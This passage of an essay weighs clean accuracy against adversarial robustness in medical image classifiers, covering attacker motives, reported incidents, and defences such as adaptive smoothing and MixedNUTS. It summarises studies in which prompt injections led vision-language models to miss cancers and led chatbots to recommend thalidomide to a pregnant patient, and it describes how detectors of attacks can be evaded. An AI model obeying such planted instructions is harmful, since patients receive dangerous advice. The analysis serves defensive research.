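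At low attack rates, the condition comes close to the position of Carlini and colleagues that any loss may be too much. Suppose that attackers alter one input in 10,000, that the robust model gains 50 points under attack, and that the costs are equal. The robust model is then worth using only if it loses less than 0.005 points of clean accuracy, or one additional error in 20,000 patients. A test set of 10,000 images would be too small to detect such a loss. A small enough loss is still worth accepting if p is above zero, r is greater than s and robust training costs nothing extra.

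### When robust training does not help under attack

If r is no greater than s, the benefit on attacked inputs is zero or negative, and no attack rate can justify losing clean accuracy. This can happen because r and s depend on what the attacker does. Researchers usually measure them with small pixel changes, but a real attacker may do something else.

Gilmer and colleagues describe the simplest alternative, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes the model gets it wrong. Accuracy under this attack is clean accuracy, so s is A, r is A − z, and the robust model is the easier target. An attacker who can choose among many inputs does better still by trying them until the model gets one wrong. In medicine, however, the attacker often has to use a particular patient's image. Finlayson and colleagues point out that X-rays and retinal photographs are almost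 as individual as fingerprints, so software could check whether an image belongs to the patient.

Another attack exploits the way robust training teaches a model to ignore small changes. Some small changes matter, such as a faint shadow that turns a normal scan into an abnormal one. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, altered images so that the correct label changed while the model's answer stayed the same. Models trained to resist small pixel changes were more vulnerable to this than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also found such images within the limit on the size of changes that the models were supposed to withstand. The danger is greatest when developers set this limit too high, so that it includes changes that a doctor would consider important.

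Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence which increases ordinary errors should be assumed to make a system less secure. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow dissented in the same paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than how easy they are to find and repeat. An attacker can produce adversarial examples for an undefended model almost at will, whereas the model's ordinary errors are scattered and harder to exploit. The medical results support him, because s is zero against the white-box attack of Finlayson and colleagues, and almost any robust training would improve on that.

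The standard model's accuracy under attack also depends on what the attacker knows. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time. Suppose a standard model has 95% clean accuracy, and a robust model has 94% and is immune to attack. The two are equally accurate when about 1% of cases are attacked if every attack on the standard model succeeds, or about 3% if only a third succeed. Hospitals shouldn't count on attacks failing that often, however, since even the black-box attack of Finlayson and colleagues made all three of their networks wrong on most images.

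### Certain harm and speculative harm

Finlayson and colleagues call the choice between preventing attacks and avoiding wrong diagnoses an ethical conundrum. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) asks whether defending against potential threats is more important than diagnosing unaltered images accurately, but does not answer. Those who put clean accuracy first can answer that definite harm to present patients outweighs speculative harm to future ones.

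As a statement about expected harm, this adds nothing to the break-even condition, which already discounts an attack by its probability. The argument has to rest on other grounds. One is the quality of the evidence, since a trial can measure the lost accuracy but not p. If guesses about p counted as much as measurements, anyone could justify any loss by imagining a bad enough attack. Another is responsibility, since a hospital that chooses the less accurate classifier causes the additional errors itself, while an attacker causes the errors that result from an attack. In the Swedish screening figures, losing one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to about 8 more missed cancers per 100,000 women. If nobody had attempted an attack, it would be hard for the hospital to justify those missed cancers to the women affected.

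The harm to present patients is certain only in total, which weakens the argument. Nobody can say beforehand which 8 women will be affected, and each of the 100,000 faces only a small additional risk, just as each faces a small risk from attacks. The point about responsibility also has limits, because a hospital that knowingly installs a classifier that attackers can defeat every time bears some of the blame when they do, much as it would for leaving a drug cabinet unlocked. And a probability that is hard to estimate isn't necessarily small. The argument does put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to give up measured accuracy, who should be able to describe a plausible attacker and what that attacker stands to gain.

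### Attackers respond to weakness

The break-even calculation treats p as a fixed number, like the share of patients with a disease. But attackers choose their targets, and a classifier that always fails under attack may attract more attacks. A hospital's current attack rate could then be a poor guide to the rate it will face after installing such a classifier.

Samsinger and colleagues examined this with game theory. In their model, a defender chooses between a standard and a robust classifier, and an attacker who can reach a certain share of the inputs decides whether to attack them. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

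(cost of an attempt + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure)

If an attempt costs $10, success brings $1,000 and failure carries no penalty, the threshold is 1%. Samsinger and colleagues think real thresholds are usually close to zero, because the law rarely punishes failed attempts. A rational attacker then attacks every input within reach, whichever classifier the defender uses. But p can't exceed the share of inputs that attackers can reach, which partly answers the objection. Samsinger and colleagues suggest this share may be as low as 1%. If so, a defender might still prefer the standard classifier, even against an attacker who never stops.

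The result changes if a failed attack carries a large penalty. A doctor caught altering images, for example, could lose their licence. With a $1,000 penalty for failure, the threshold in the example rises to about 50%, so a robust classifier that defeats 60% of attempts would deter the attacker, and all patients would get its full clean accuracy. If all errors count equally and the standard classifier always fails under attack, the robust one would again be the better choice whenever z is below pA, where p is now the share of inputs that the attacker would otherwise have altered. The optimistic assumption of Raff and colleagues is therefore reasonable for a model that deters attacks. But deterrence requires someone to notice failed attempts, and when an adversarial example fails, the classifier just gives the correct diagnosis.

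A hospital could also start with the accurate classifier and replace it if attacks appear. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts check a random sample of predictions to estimate an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks. If 3,000 checked cases contained none, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. But replacing the classifier may take much longer than discovering the problem. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most American hospitals still used disease codes from 1978, although their successor had come out in 1990. If an attack method spread quickly, patients could remain exposed for years.

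### Errors under attack may cost more

The other main reply concerns c_a. Raff and colleagues themselves say that it isn't realistic to assume equal costs. A bank that grants a loan by mistake can often recover the money from an honest customer, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. They expect the costs to differ by orders of magnitude in such cases, which can make a robust model worthwhile. The effect on the break-even attack rate is large. For a robust model that gains 50 points under attack:

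| Cost of an attacked error relative to an ordinary one | Break-even rate if the model loses 1 point of clean accuracy | Break-even rate if it loses 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 times | 0.20% | 1.0% |
| 100 times | 0.02% | 0.10% |

In medicine, an error caused by an attack may be worse than an ordinary one partly because it is harder to catch. When Finlayson and colleagues attacked three networks with full knowledge of them, average confidence rose from between 90% and 96% on ordinary images to 100% on the altered ones. A doctor who relies on low confidence as a warning sign would get no warning. An attacker can also pick borderline cases, where specialists disagree about the diagnosis and a wrong answer raises no suspicion.

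But some attacks would do less harm than an ordinary error. If a dermatologist alters a picture of a harmless mole to get paid for removing it, the patient has an unnecessary minor operation, whereas an ordinary error can mean a missed melanoma. The ratio of the harm from an attack to the harm from an ordinary error therefore depends on the attacker's motive. A hospital that worries mainly about billing fraud should use a much lower ratio than one that worries about someone trying to injure patients.

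In the 2025 version of their paper, Raff and colleagues observe that hospitals don't yet seem to suffer from adversarial attacks on their models. They attribute this to the attacks taking more effort and bringing less reward than ransomware, in which criminals lock a hospital's files and demand payment. As ordinary security improves, they argue, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in, so companies should at least plan for robustness in the long term. They say it should already be a primary concern for some organisations, including suppliers whose commercially successful models run inside their customers' systems. The maker of a widely used diagnostic program fits that description, even if none of the hospitals that buy it would be worth attacking alone.

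## The case for making robustness a condition of safety

In the break-even calculation, robustness is worth some loss of clean accuracy once attacks are common enough. The opposing view is that robustness is a minimum standard a diagnostic program must meet before doctors rely on it, much as a scanner needs sound electrical insulation however rarely the wiring fails. Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, argues that developers of medical AI should optimise clean and robust accuracy together and give them "near-equal priority". Wasserman reasons that humans will have to hand over some tasks, such as classifying images, if AI is to bring good diagnosis to more people. In those tasks, a surgical pin or a speck of dust can change the answer. Whether training against attackers helps with such accidents is a separate question,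 but Wasserman also cites the spread of cyberwarfare against civilians. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* likewise calls for exceptionally robust defences in medicine, although it leaves open whether they should take priority over accuracy on ordinary images.

Giving robustness nearly the same priority as clean accuracy is a strong requirement. Under the break-even condition, a point of clean accuracy and a point of accuracy under attack count the same only if (1 − p)c_n equals p × c_a. If attackers alter one input in 100, an error under attack must be 99 times as bad as an ordinary one. If they alter one in 10,000, it must be about 10,000 times as bad, and few attacks could be that much worse than an ordinary misdiagnosis, which can already kill. Unless attacks are common, supporters of a minimum standard therefore need reasons beyond expected harm.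 The best reasons concern how standard models fail under attack and who gets hurt.

### Collapse under attack

A standard model's accuracy doesn't slip by a few points under attack. The survey reports how one network, which sorts photographs of the retina into two classes, performed as attackers made larger changes and had different kinds of access:

| Largest change per pixel | Attacker has the network | Attacker sees only its outputs | Attacker has only a different network |
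|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 1/255 | 12.8% | 13.3% | 47.5% |
| 2/255 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 36.7% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 27.9% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 10.4% |

An attacker with access to the network can make it far less accurate than a coin toss, which would be right half the time, by changing each pixel by a single brightness step. This network was weak to begin with, but the much more accurate ones that Finlayson and colleagues attacked also fell to 0%. Accuracy falls less when the attacker has to work with a different network. In the same survey, such an attack at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of a network that sorts skin images into several classes from 60.0% to 38.5%.

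Wasserman's results are mixed. A standard network for skin lesions had 90.5% clean accuracy. The smallest change tested cut its accuracy by 24%, and a change eight times larger, still far too small to see, brought it to zero. A standard network for collapsed lungs kept 80.5% accuracy even when the permitted change was 32 times larger than that. Wasserman's attack probably failed to find the changes that would have worked, since Finlayson and colleagues attacked the same type of network, trained on the same collection of X-rays, and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

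The other reason is that an attack can target a particular patient. A model with 95% clean accuracy gives a wrong answer for about one in 20 ordinary patients on average, and nobody chooses which ones. A successful attacker can make an error almost certain for a chosen patient, and can make the model miss a cancer rather than raise a false alarm. A calculation of expected harm adds up these risks without regard to who bears them, but a person can reasonably object to a system that leaves anyone with an enemy unprotected. It's harder to say how many extra missed cancers among other patients that protection would justify, since it makes little difference to a patient with an undetected tumour whether anyone intended the error.

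### Who would attack, and why

Samuel Finlayson and his colleagues expect most attackers to want money. Murder is an unlikely motive because, as Finlayson said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), "There's way more effective ways to kill a person." The group cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. One common form is upcoding, in which a clinic bills for a more expensive service than it provided. Finlayson and his colleagues think upcoding is arguably a kind of adversarial attack already, because the clinic shapes its records to get the decision it wants from the insurer's software.

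They expect fraud to become more technical as insurers check claims more closely. One dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Suppose insurers respond to such cases by running a melanoma classifier on every mole before they pay for its removal. A fraudulent dermatologist might first send in photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then starts checking whose skin is in the picture, the dermatologist might alter photographs of the right patient instead.

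Insurers could cheat too. If a rule required them to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed diabetic eye disease, they could alter the images of mild cases so that fewer patients qualified. A drug company could alter the scans in a clinical trial if regulators let software measure whether tumours had shrunk. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which cancer drugs had earned a median of up to $1.67 billion four years after approval.

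Some attackers might mean well. In another hypothetical example from Finlayson and colleagues (2019), a doctor is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller, but the insurer's software will refuse the prescription because it rates the patient as likely to misuse opioids. The doctor could word the record so as to get the prescription approved. The pressure to do this has grown since 2019. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot programme that uses AI in decisions about what Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, will cover. An 83-year-old man with a painful back condition was refused an injection three times, although his doctors had sent more documentation, and then learned that AI had made the decision. Nothing suggests that anyone tried to deceive the AI, but doctors whose patients are refused in this way have a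 sympathetic reason to try.

Fraud like the dermatologist's usually does a patient less harm than a missed cancer, which weakens the case for a minimum standard. Fraud by an insurer or a drug company could do much more harm. The insurer's would leave patients with treatable eye disease without surgery, and the drug company's could bring a useless drug to everyone with that cancer. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) also lists blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors engaged in cyberwarfare, whose aim is to cause or threaten harm.

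### Attacks on vision-language models

The networks that Finlayson and colleagues attacked could only choose between two answers. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question in ordinary language and write a reply. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, tested an attack called MedFocusLeak on six such models, using 1,000 medical images. The attackers had no access to the target models and prepared the altered images with other models that anyone can download.

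Ghosh and colleagues score each attack from 0 to 1, based on how wrong the written diagnosis was, as rated by a language model, and how closely the altered image resembled the original. MedFocusLeak scored 0.67 on InternVL, a model with published weights (the parameters set in training), and about 0.41 on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading commercial models of 2025. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the largest change in the retinal test. With the limit lowered to 4/255, it still scored 0.30 on Gemini. In one case, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as completely normal.

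These scores don't measure the share of patients who would be misdiagnosed. A smaller test comes closer, in which the attack made BioMedLLaMA-Vision, a model specialised for medicine, answer wrongly more than 90% of the time on 100 chest X-rays. Three medical interns also rated the altered images higher in quality than images from two earlier attacks. That is modest evidence that the changes are hard to see, since experienced radiologists might notice more.

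Because vision-language models follow instructions, they are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the text or image that the model receives. Clusmann and colleagues tested this on images from 18 patients, all with confirmed cancers that looked highly suspicious. They made 594 attacks in total on four models, trying to make them overlook the cancer. The attacker needed access to the image or text before the model received it, but not to the model itself.

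| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The middle column matters as much as the last one because even without an attack, these models missed between a sixth and two fifths of conspicuous cancers. No hospital should have relied on them for diagnosis. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may miss fewer cancers.

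Newer language models don't necessarily resist manipulation better when they give medical advice. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models, half of them with a prompt injection. The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection and in 4 of the 108 without one. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later, after the simulated patient had asked about safety. In October 2025 the team tried to make three flagship models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The attack succeeded in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the three recommended thalidomide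 without the attack.

Five attempts per model are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that strong models could fail in a way that might ruin a life. This isn't evidence that hospitals should accept lower clean accuracy to prevent such failures, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes in pixels, whereas a prompt injection works when the model interprets the instruction correctly and follows it. The remedies therefore differ. When Clusmann and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ethically, the share of successful attacks fell from 64.8% to 27.8% without retraining, though the same instruction didn't help the other three models. The prompt injection results support a minimum standard for resisting manipulation in general, but they give little guidance on how far to raise β in TRADES.

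### How much access an attacker needs

Defenders of clean accuracy can reply that the most alarming figures come from tests in which the attacker has the network itself. Companies that sell diagnostic programs usually keep the weights private, and the retinal network did much better when the attacker had only a different network on which to develop the attack.

But an attacker may not need the weights. The retinal network did almost as badly against an attacker who could only send it images and see its outputs. A clinic that has bought a diagnostic program can send it as many images as it likes, and in the billing examples the clinic is the attacker. Weights are also increasingly easy to get. Several of the models in the MedFocusLeak study are free to download, as are the models Ghosh and colleagues used to prepare the attack. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that nearly all the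 most successful medical classifiers were adapted from a few public networks, which makes it easier for an attacker to build a similar classifier and practise on it. The danger is probably greatest for a hospital that takes a public model and changes little.

Every attack also requires access to the patient's image or text, which is easier to get than it sounds. The dermatologist takes the photograph and the drug company runs the trial, so both already have access. Outsiders can gain access too. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals often receive scans from external radiologists, sometimes on unprotected discs, and will probably send images to outside companies for analysis by a vision-language model.

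Some kinds of access make the model's robustness irrelevant. Lee and colleagues imagine malicious code in the patient's web browser that changes a message before it reaches the model. Such code could presumably also change the reply, so that even a perfectly robust model would appear to recommend thalidomide. Robustness helps most against people who can influence a model's input but not alter its output, such as a clinic that submits claims to an insurer's software.

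### The record of real attacks

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. No hospital, regulator or manufacturer appears to have confirmed one on a diagnostic classifier since then. The closest thing is a claim on an anonymous website. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* alleges that in 2026 someone altered between 340 and 400 chest X-rays at an unnamed NHS trust in the east of England so that an AI screening program would miss disease. It doesn't name the program's maker, and no official body or news organisation seems to have corroborated it. It also describes an attack designed to make the program confidently wrong, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the maker noticed because the program's scores had become unusually uncertain. Until someone confirms the story, it shouldn't count as evidence.

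Other cyberattacks on hospitals are common and well documented. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports that these attacks have reached unprecedented levels and that radiology departments are especially vulnerable. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends) describes how one fraudulent email forced a county's health service to work with pen and paper for months. In 2024, attackers stole more than 2,000 patient records from Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust (Healthcare Management, *Trust reveals thousands of records were stolen during cyber attack*).

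None of these attacks altered a classifier's input, so a robust classifier would not have prevented them. But they show that criminals can get into hospital networks, where they might be able to alter images, and that some will put patients at risk for money. Raff and colleagues point to the easier profits from ransomware, which may be why no one has confirmed an attack on a classifier.

Another possible explanation is that nobody is looking for altered data. In *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick*, Thompson, Khalid and colleagues interviewed 12 American clinicians and surveyed 303 in the United States, Britain and Canada. The clinicians thought that altered test results or images could be catastrophic, yet none mentioned any safeguard or training against them. They trusted themselves to notice data that didn't fit the patient. That may work in an emergency department,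 where a normal scan of a gravely ill person looks odd, but it works much less well in screening, where most people feel healthy and a clear mammogram looks normal even if it has been altered.

Closer inspection may not reveal that an image has been altered. For *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), researchers altered mammograms to add or remove signs of cancer. Murphy reported for Health Imaging that an AI model misread 69.1% of the altered images, and that five breast radiologists correctly told real images from fake ones between 29% and 71% of the time. The study tested only one AI model. The researchers, like Finlayson and colleagues, count insurance fraud among the likely motives for such attacks.

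Detection is also likely to be slow. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) studies a related attack, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. It estimates, from hypothetical scenarios rather than actual incidents, that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect such an attack.

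Even so, the lack of reported attacks is some evidence that they are rare. If each attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance of hearing about none of 300 attacks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. We could then be fairly confident that there had been fewer than 300. If AI programs had read 10 million images in that time, and each attack altered one image, attackers would have altered fewer than 0.003% of them. That is well below the break-even rate of 0.02% for a robust model that gains 50 points of accuracy under attack and loses one point of clean accuracy, even if an error under attack is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one. But if only one attack in 1,000 became public, the limit would rise to 0.03%, and we could no longer conclude from the lack of reports that the attack rate was below break-even.

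Nobody knows the chance of discovery, and for careful billing fraud it could be very low. The calculation also assumes that attacks happen one image at a time. An intruder who altered every scan in one hospital for a month might never be discovered, and would raise that hospital's rate to 100% while barely changing the worldwide rate.

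## The case that a system can have both

A robust model that classified ordinary images as accurately as a standard one would settle the argument, because it would be the safer choice at any attack rate. Researchers who hope to build such a model often agree with those who put clean accuracy first that robust models are unlikely to be very useful if they have to do worse on ordinary inputs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* accepts this but argues that robust models don't have to be less accurate.

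### Distances between classes

The argument starts from the distance between each image in four standard datasets and the closest image with a different label. The study measured this distance as the largest difference between the two images at any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), because the attacker's budget ε limits the same quantity.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
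|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. SVHN has the smallest distance between classes relative to the perturbation budget, and that distance is still three times the budget.

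If every possible image of one class is more than 2ε away from every possible image of any other class, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy. An attacker can move an image by at most ε, so the image stays within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other class. The nearest class is therefore still the correct one. The impossibility theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because the classes in their artificial problem overlap.

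The proof doesn't show how to build the classifier, which would need to know every possible image of each class. A real classifier has only its training images, which are a poor substitute. Bai and colleagues report that assigning CIFAR-10 images to the class of their nearest training images gives only about 35% clean accuracy. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every cat in the training set, but it is also far from every dog, so the nearest image may well show a cat.

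Robust training of neural networks carries over badly to new images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports a CIFAR-10 experiment in which an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the training images and 83.5% of the test images correctly. Under attack, the figures were 93% and 43.5%. The network could clearly represent a robust boundary around the images it had seen, so the difficulty was generalising to new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES improved both figures by one to two points, but clean accuracy was still 7 points below that of ordinary training. Better training can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, but nobody has yet recovered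 all of it this way.

The study did not measure medical images. They would probably pass the same test, because two patients' chest X-rays differ so much in anatomy that at least one pixel will almost always differ by more than the budget, whatever the diagnoses. Passing would not be enough for the proof, which covers all possible images, including the same lung with and without an early tumour. If the tumour is a faint shadow that changes no pixel by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn both images into the same picture halfway between them, and any classifier must then be wrong about one of them. Many diseases also develop gradually, so some patients will lie just on either side of any line between healthy and diseased, whereas few photographs show something halfway between a dog and a truck. Separation is therefore plausible for conspicuous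 disease but doubtful for the early disease that screening is meant to find, unless the budget is much smaller.

### Mixing a standard and a robust model

Bai and colleagues avoid training a single network to do both jobs. Their method, adaptive smoothing, runs a standard model and a robust model on the same image. Each model gives every class a probability, and the method combines the two:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × standard model's probability + α × robust model's probability

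The system outputs the class with the highest mixed probability. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α increases the robust model's influence on the output.

An attacker can do whatever they like to the standard model, but its influence has a limit. At worst, it gives a wrong class a probability of 1 and the correct class 0, which adds 1 − α to the wrong class. Suppose that the robust model still gives the correct answer, and that its probability for that answer exceeds its probability for any other class by at least a margin m. This lead is worth αm in the mixture. The correct answer therefore survives if αm is at least 1 − α, or

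m ≥ (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.6, the robust model needs a margin of at least 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.80 and a wrong class 0.10, its margin is 0.70. Even if an attack makes the standard model give that wrong class a probability of 1, the correct class narrowly wins, with 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 against 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 = 0.46. If the robust model's probabilities were 0.75 and 0.15, the correct class would lose by 0.45 to 0.49. No margin can exceed 1, so the guarantee requires α to be at least 0.5.

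The guarantee holds only if the robust model keeps its margin under every change the attacker may make, and it protects the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Attacking an adversarially trained network gives testers only an estimate of its margin. Some other robust models have a proven margin, including those that average their predictions over many noisy copies of an image.

So far this explains why the mixture stays robust, but not why it is more accurate on ordinary images. The reason is that robust models tend to be unsure when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues measured the average lead of the top class over the runner-up for two CIFAR-10 networks:

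| Model | Ordinary image, right answer | Ordinary image, wrong answer | Attacked image, right answer | Attacked image, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.70 | – | 0.99 |
| Robust | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

With α = 0.6, the mixture multiplies the robust model's lead by 0.6 and the standard model's by 0.4. If both models are choosing between the same two classes and only the standard model is right about an ordinary image, its lead of 0.98 counts for 0.39 and the robust model's typical lead of 0.43 counts for 0.26, so the mixture gives the correct answer. If an attacker fools only the standard model, its lead of 0.99 counts for 0.40 and the robust model's lead of 0.77 counts for 0.46, so the mixture is still correct.

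A hospital could also change α at any time without retraining. When Bai and colleagues mixed an ordinary network with a TRADES network, the mixture reached about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy against a twenty-step attack. It did much better than networks of the same type that they trained with intermediate values of β.

### The mixing network and attacks on it

A fixed α weights the two models the same way on every image, although the standard model should get more weight on ordinary images and the robust one should usually get more on attacked images. Bai and colleagues therefore trained a third network, called the mixing network, to set α for each image. It takes in signals from the inner layers of both models and outputs a value of α between 0 and 1. They trained it on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images and left the two original models unchanged.

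They also proved that a perfect choice of α exists if the classes are far enough apart. It is 0 whenever the standard model is right and 1 otherwise, and the mixture then does at least as well as the better model on any kind of input. But choosing α this way requires already knowing the correct answer, so this proof, like the earlier one, shows that a solution exists without giving a way to find it.

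The trained network achieved part of that ideal. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the standard model had 91.38% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the robust model had 75.22% and 42.67%. Adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% and 38.72%, which is about ten points higher than the robust model on clean images and about four points lower under attack.

The mixing network is essentially a detector of attacks, and an attacker can target it too. Someone who knows the whole system can look for a change that fools the standard model and also lowers α, so that the fooled model decides. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a double attack brought a similar detector's success rate close to zero. They trained their own mixing network against double attacks, and the results depended heavily on which attacks they used. These figures come from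 smaller models on CIFAR-100, where the robust model alone had 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack:

| Attack used to train the mixing network | Clean accuracy | Under twenty-step PGD with full access | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without access to the mixing network | 83.99% | 30.59% | 23.54% |
| PGD with full access | 83.96% | 34.48% | 26.37% |
| Two parts of AutoAttack | 80.90% | 38.92% | 32.94% |

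When the mixing network was trained only on the weaker attacks, the system lost much of its robustness against a stronger one. Training on two of AutoAttack's four parts worked better, even though the test used all four, and an additional attack aimed at lowering α reduced robust accuracy only slightly, to 32.80%. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how the system would fare against attacks that haven't been invented yet. One remedy is to keep α at or above a fixed value such as 0.6, which sacrifices some clean accuracy. With that minimum, even an attacker who completely controlled the mixing network could not overturn an answer that the robust model gives with a margin of at least 0.667.

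### MixedNUTS

The following year, the group did without the mixing network in *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), keeping α fixed and changing the probabilities that go into the mixture.

They first set the standard model's probability to 1 for its chosen class and 0 for every other class. This gives more weight to its correct answers on ordinary images but makes little difference under attack, because a fooled standard model is already almost certain of its wrong answer. They then adjusted the robust model's scores, suppressing those below a threshold and raising the rest to a power, so that the top class's lead over its rivals grew if it was large and shrank if it was small.

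When the two models agree, the system gives their shared answer. When they disagree, it gives the robust model's answer only if the robust model scores that answer higher than the standard model's answer by more than (1 − α)/α, measured after the stretching. In the CIFAR-100 system, α is 0.986, so the threshold is about 0.014. The standard model's answer therefore overrides the robust model's only when the robust model's scores for the two answers are nearly equal.

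The method needs no further training. To choose α and the three numbers that control the stretching, Bai and colleagues attacked the robust model on 1,000 images. This took one graphics processor about an hour for CIFAR-100 and almost three hours for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A laptop then found the best combination of the four values within ten seconds.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Computation per image (billion operations) |
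|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 98.50% | 0% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 93.27% | 71.07% | 121 |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 151 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 91.38% | 0% | 30 |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 75.22% | 42.67% | 78 |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 108 |
| ImageNet, standard | 86.18% | 0% | 69 |
| ImageNet, robust | 78.92% | 59.56% | 68 |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% | 137 |

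Compared with the robust model, MixedNUTS gained more clean accuracy than it lost in robust accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, it gained 7.86 points and lost 0.87. Adaptive smoothing, using the same two models on CIFAR-100, had 2.1 points more clean accuracy than MixedNUTS but 3.1 points less robust accuracy.

These robustness figures are fairly trustworthy. The all-or-nothing step blocks the calculations that most attacks rely on, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Bai and colleagues addressed this by letting the attacker calculate on a smoother copy of the system. When they gave the attacker less of this help, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, and they reported the lower figure.

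### Models with adjustable robustness

Another approach keeps a single network and lets its user choose the balance after training. Ordinarily, changing the balance requires training a new model with a different weight on robustness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, made this weight an input to the network, alongside the image. During training, they picked a weight at random for each image and used it both as the input and in the loss, so the network learned to behave differently at each setting. The weight controls how much the network scales and shifts each layer's signals.

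The first version did poorly because it tended to fit either the ordinary images or the attacked ones and neglect the others. The average and spread of the signals inside a network were quite different under purely ordinary training than with even a little adversarial training. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the zero-robustness setting its own normalisation layers, which rescale these signals. Other researchers have since tried a similar separation in medical classifiers. With separate layers, users could move a single model on SVHN from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% and 37.32%. The model matched or beat networks trained separately for each balance, although the test used a seven-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack would probably give lower robust figures.

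An adjustable model makes it cheap to find a suitable balance, but at any one setting it still has to trade one accuracy for the other. A more recent model shows how much depends on choosing the right setting. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a network whose additional input is the expected strength of the attack. On CIFAR-10, with a twenty-step PGD attack, it compared with conventionally trained networks of the same type as follows:

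| Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.09% | 0% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| Adjustable network, set to no attack | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| Adjustable network, set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |

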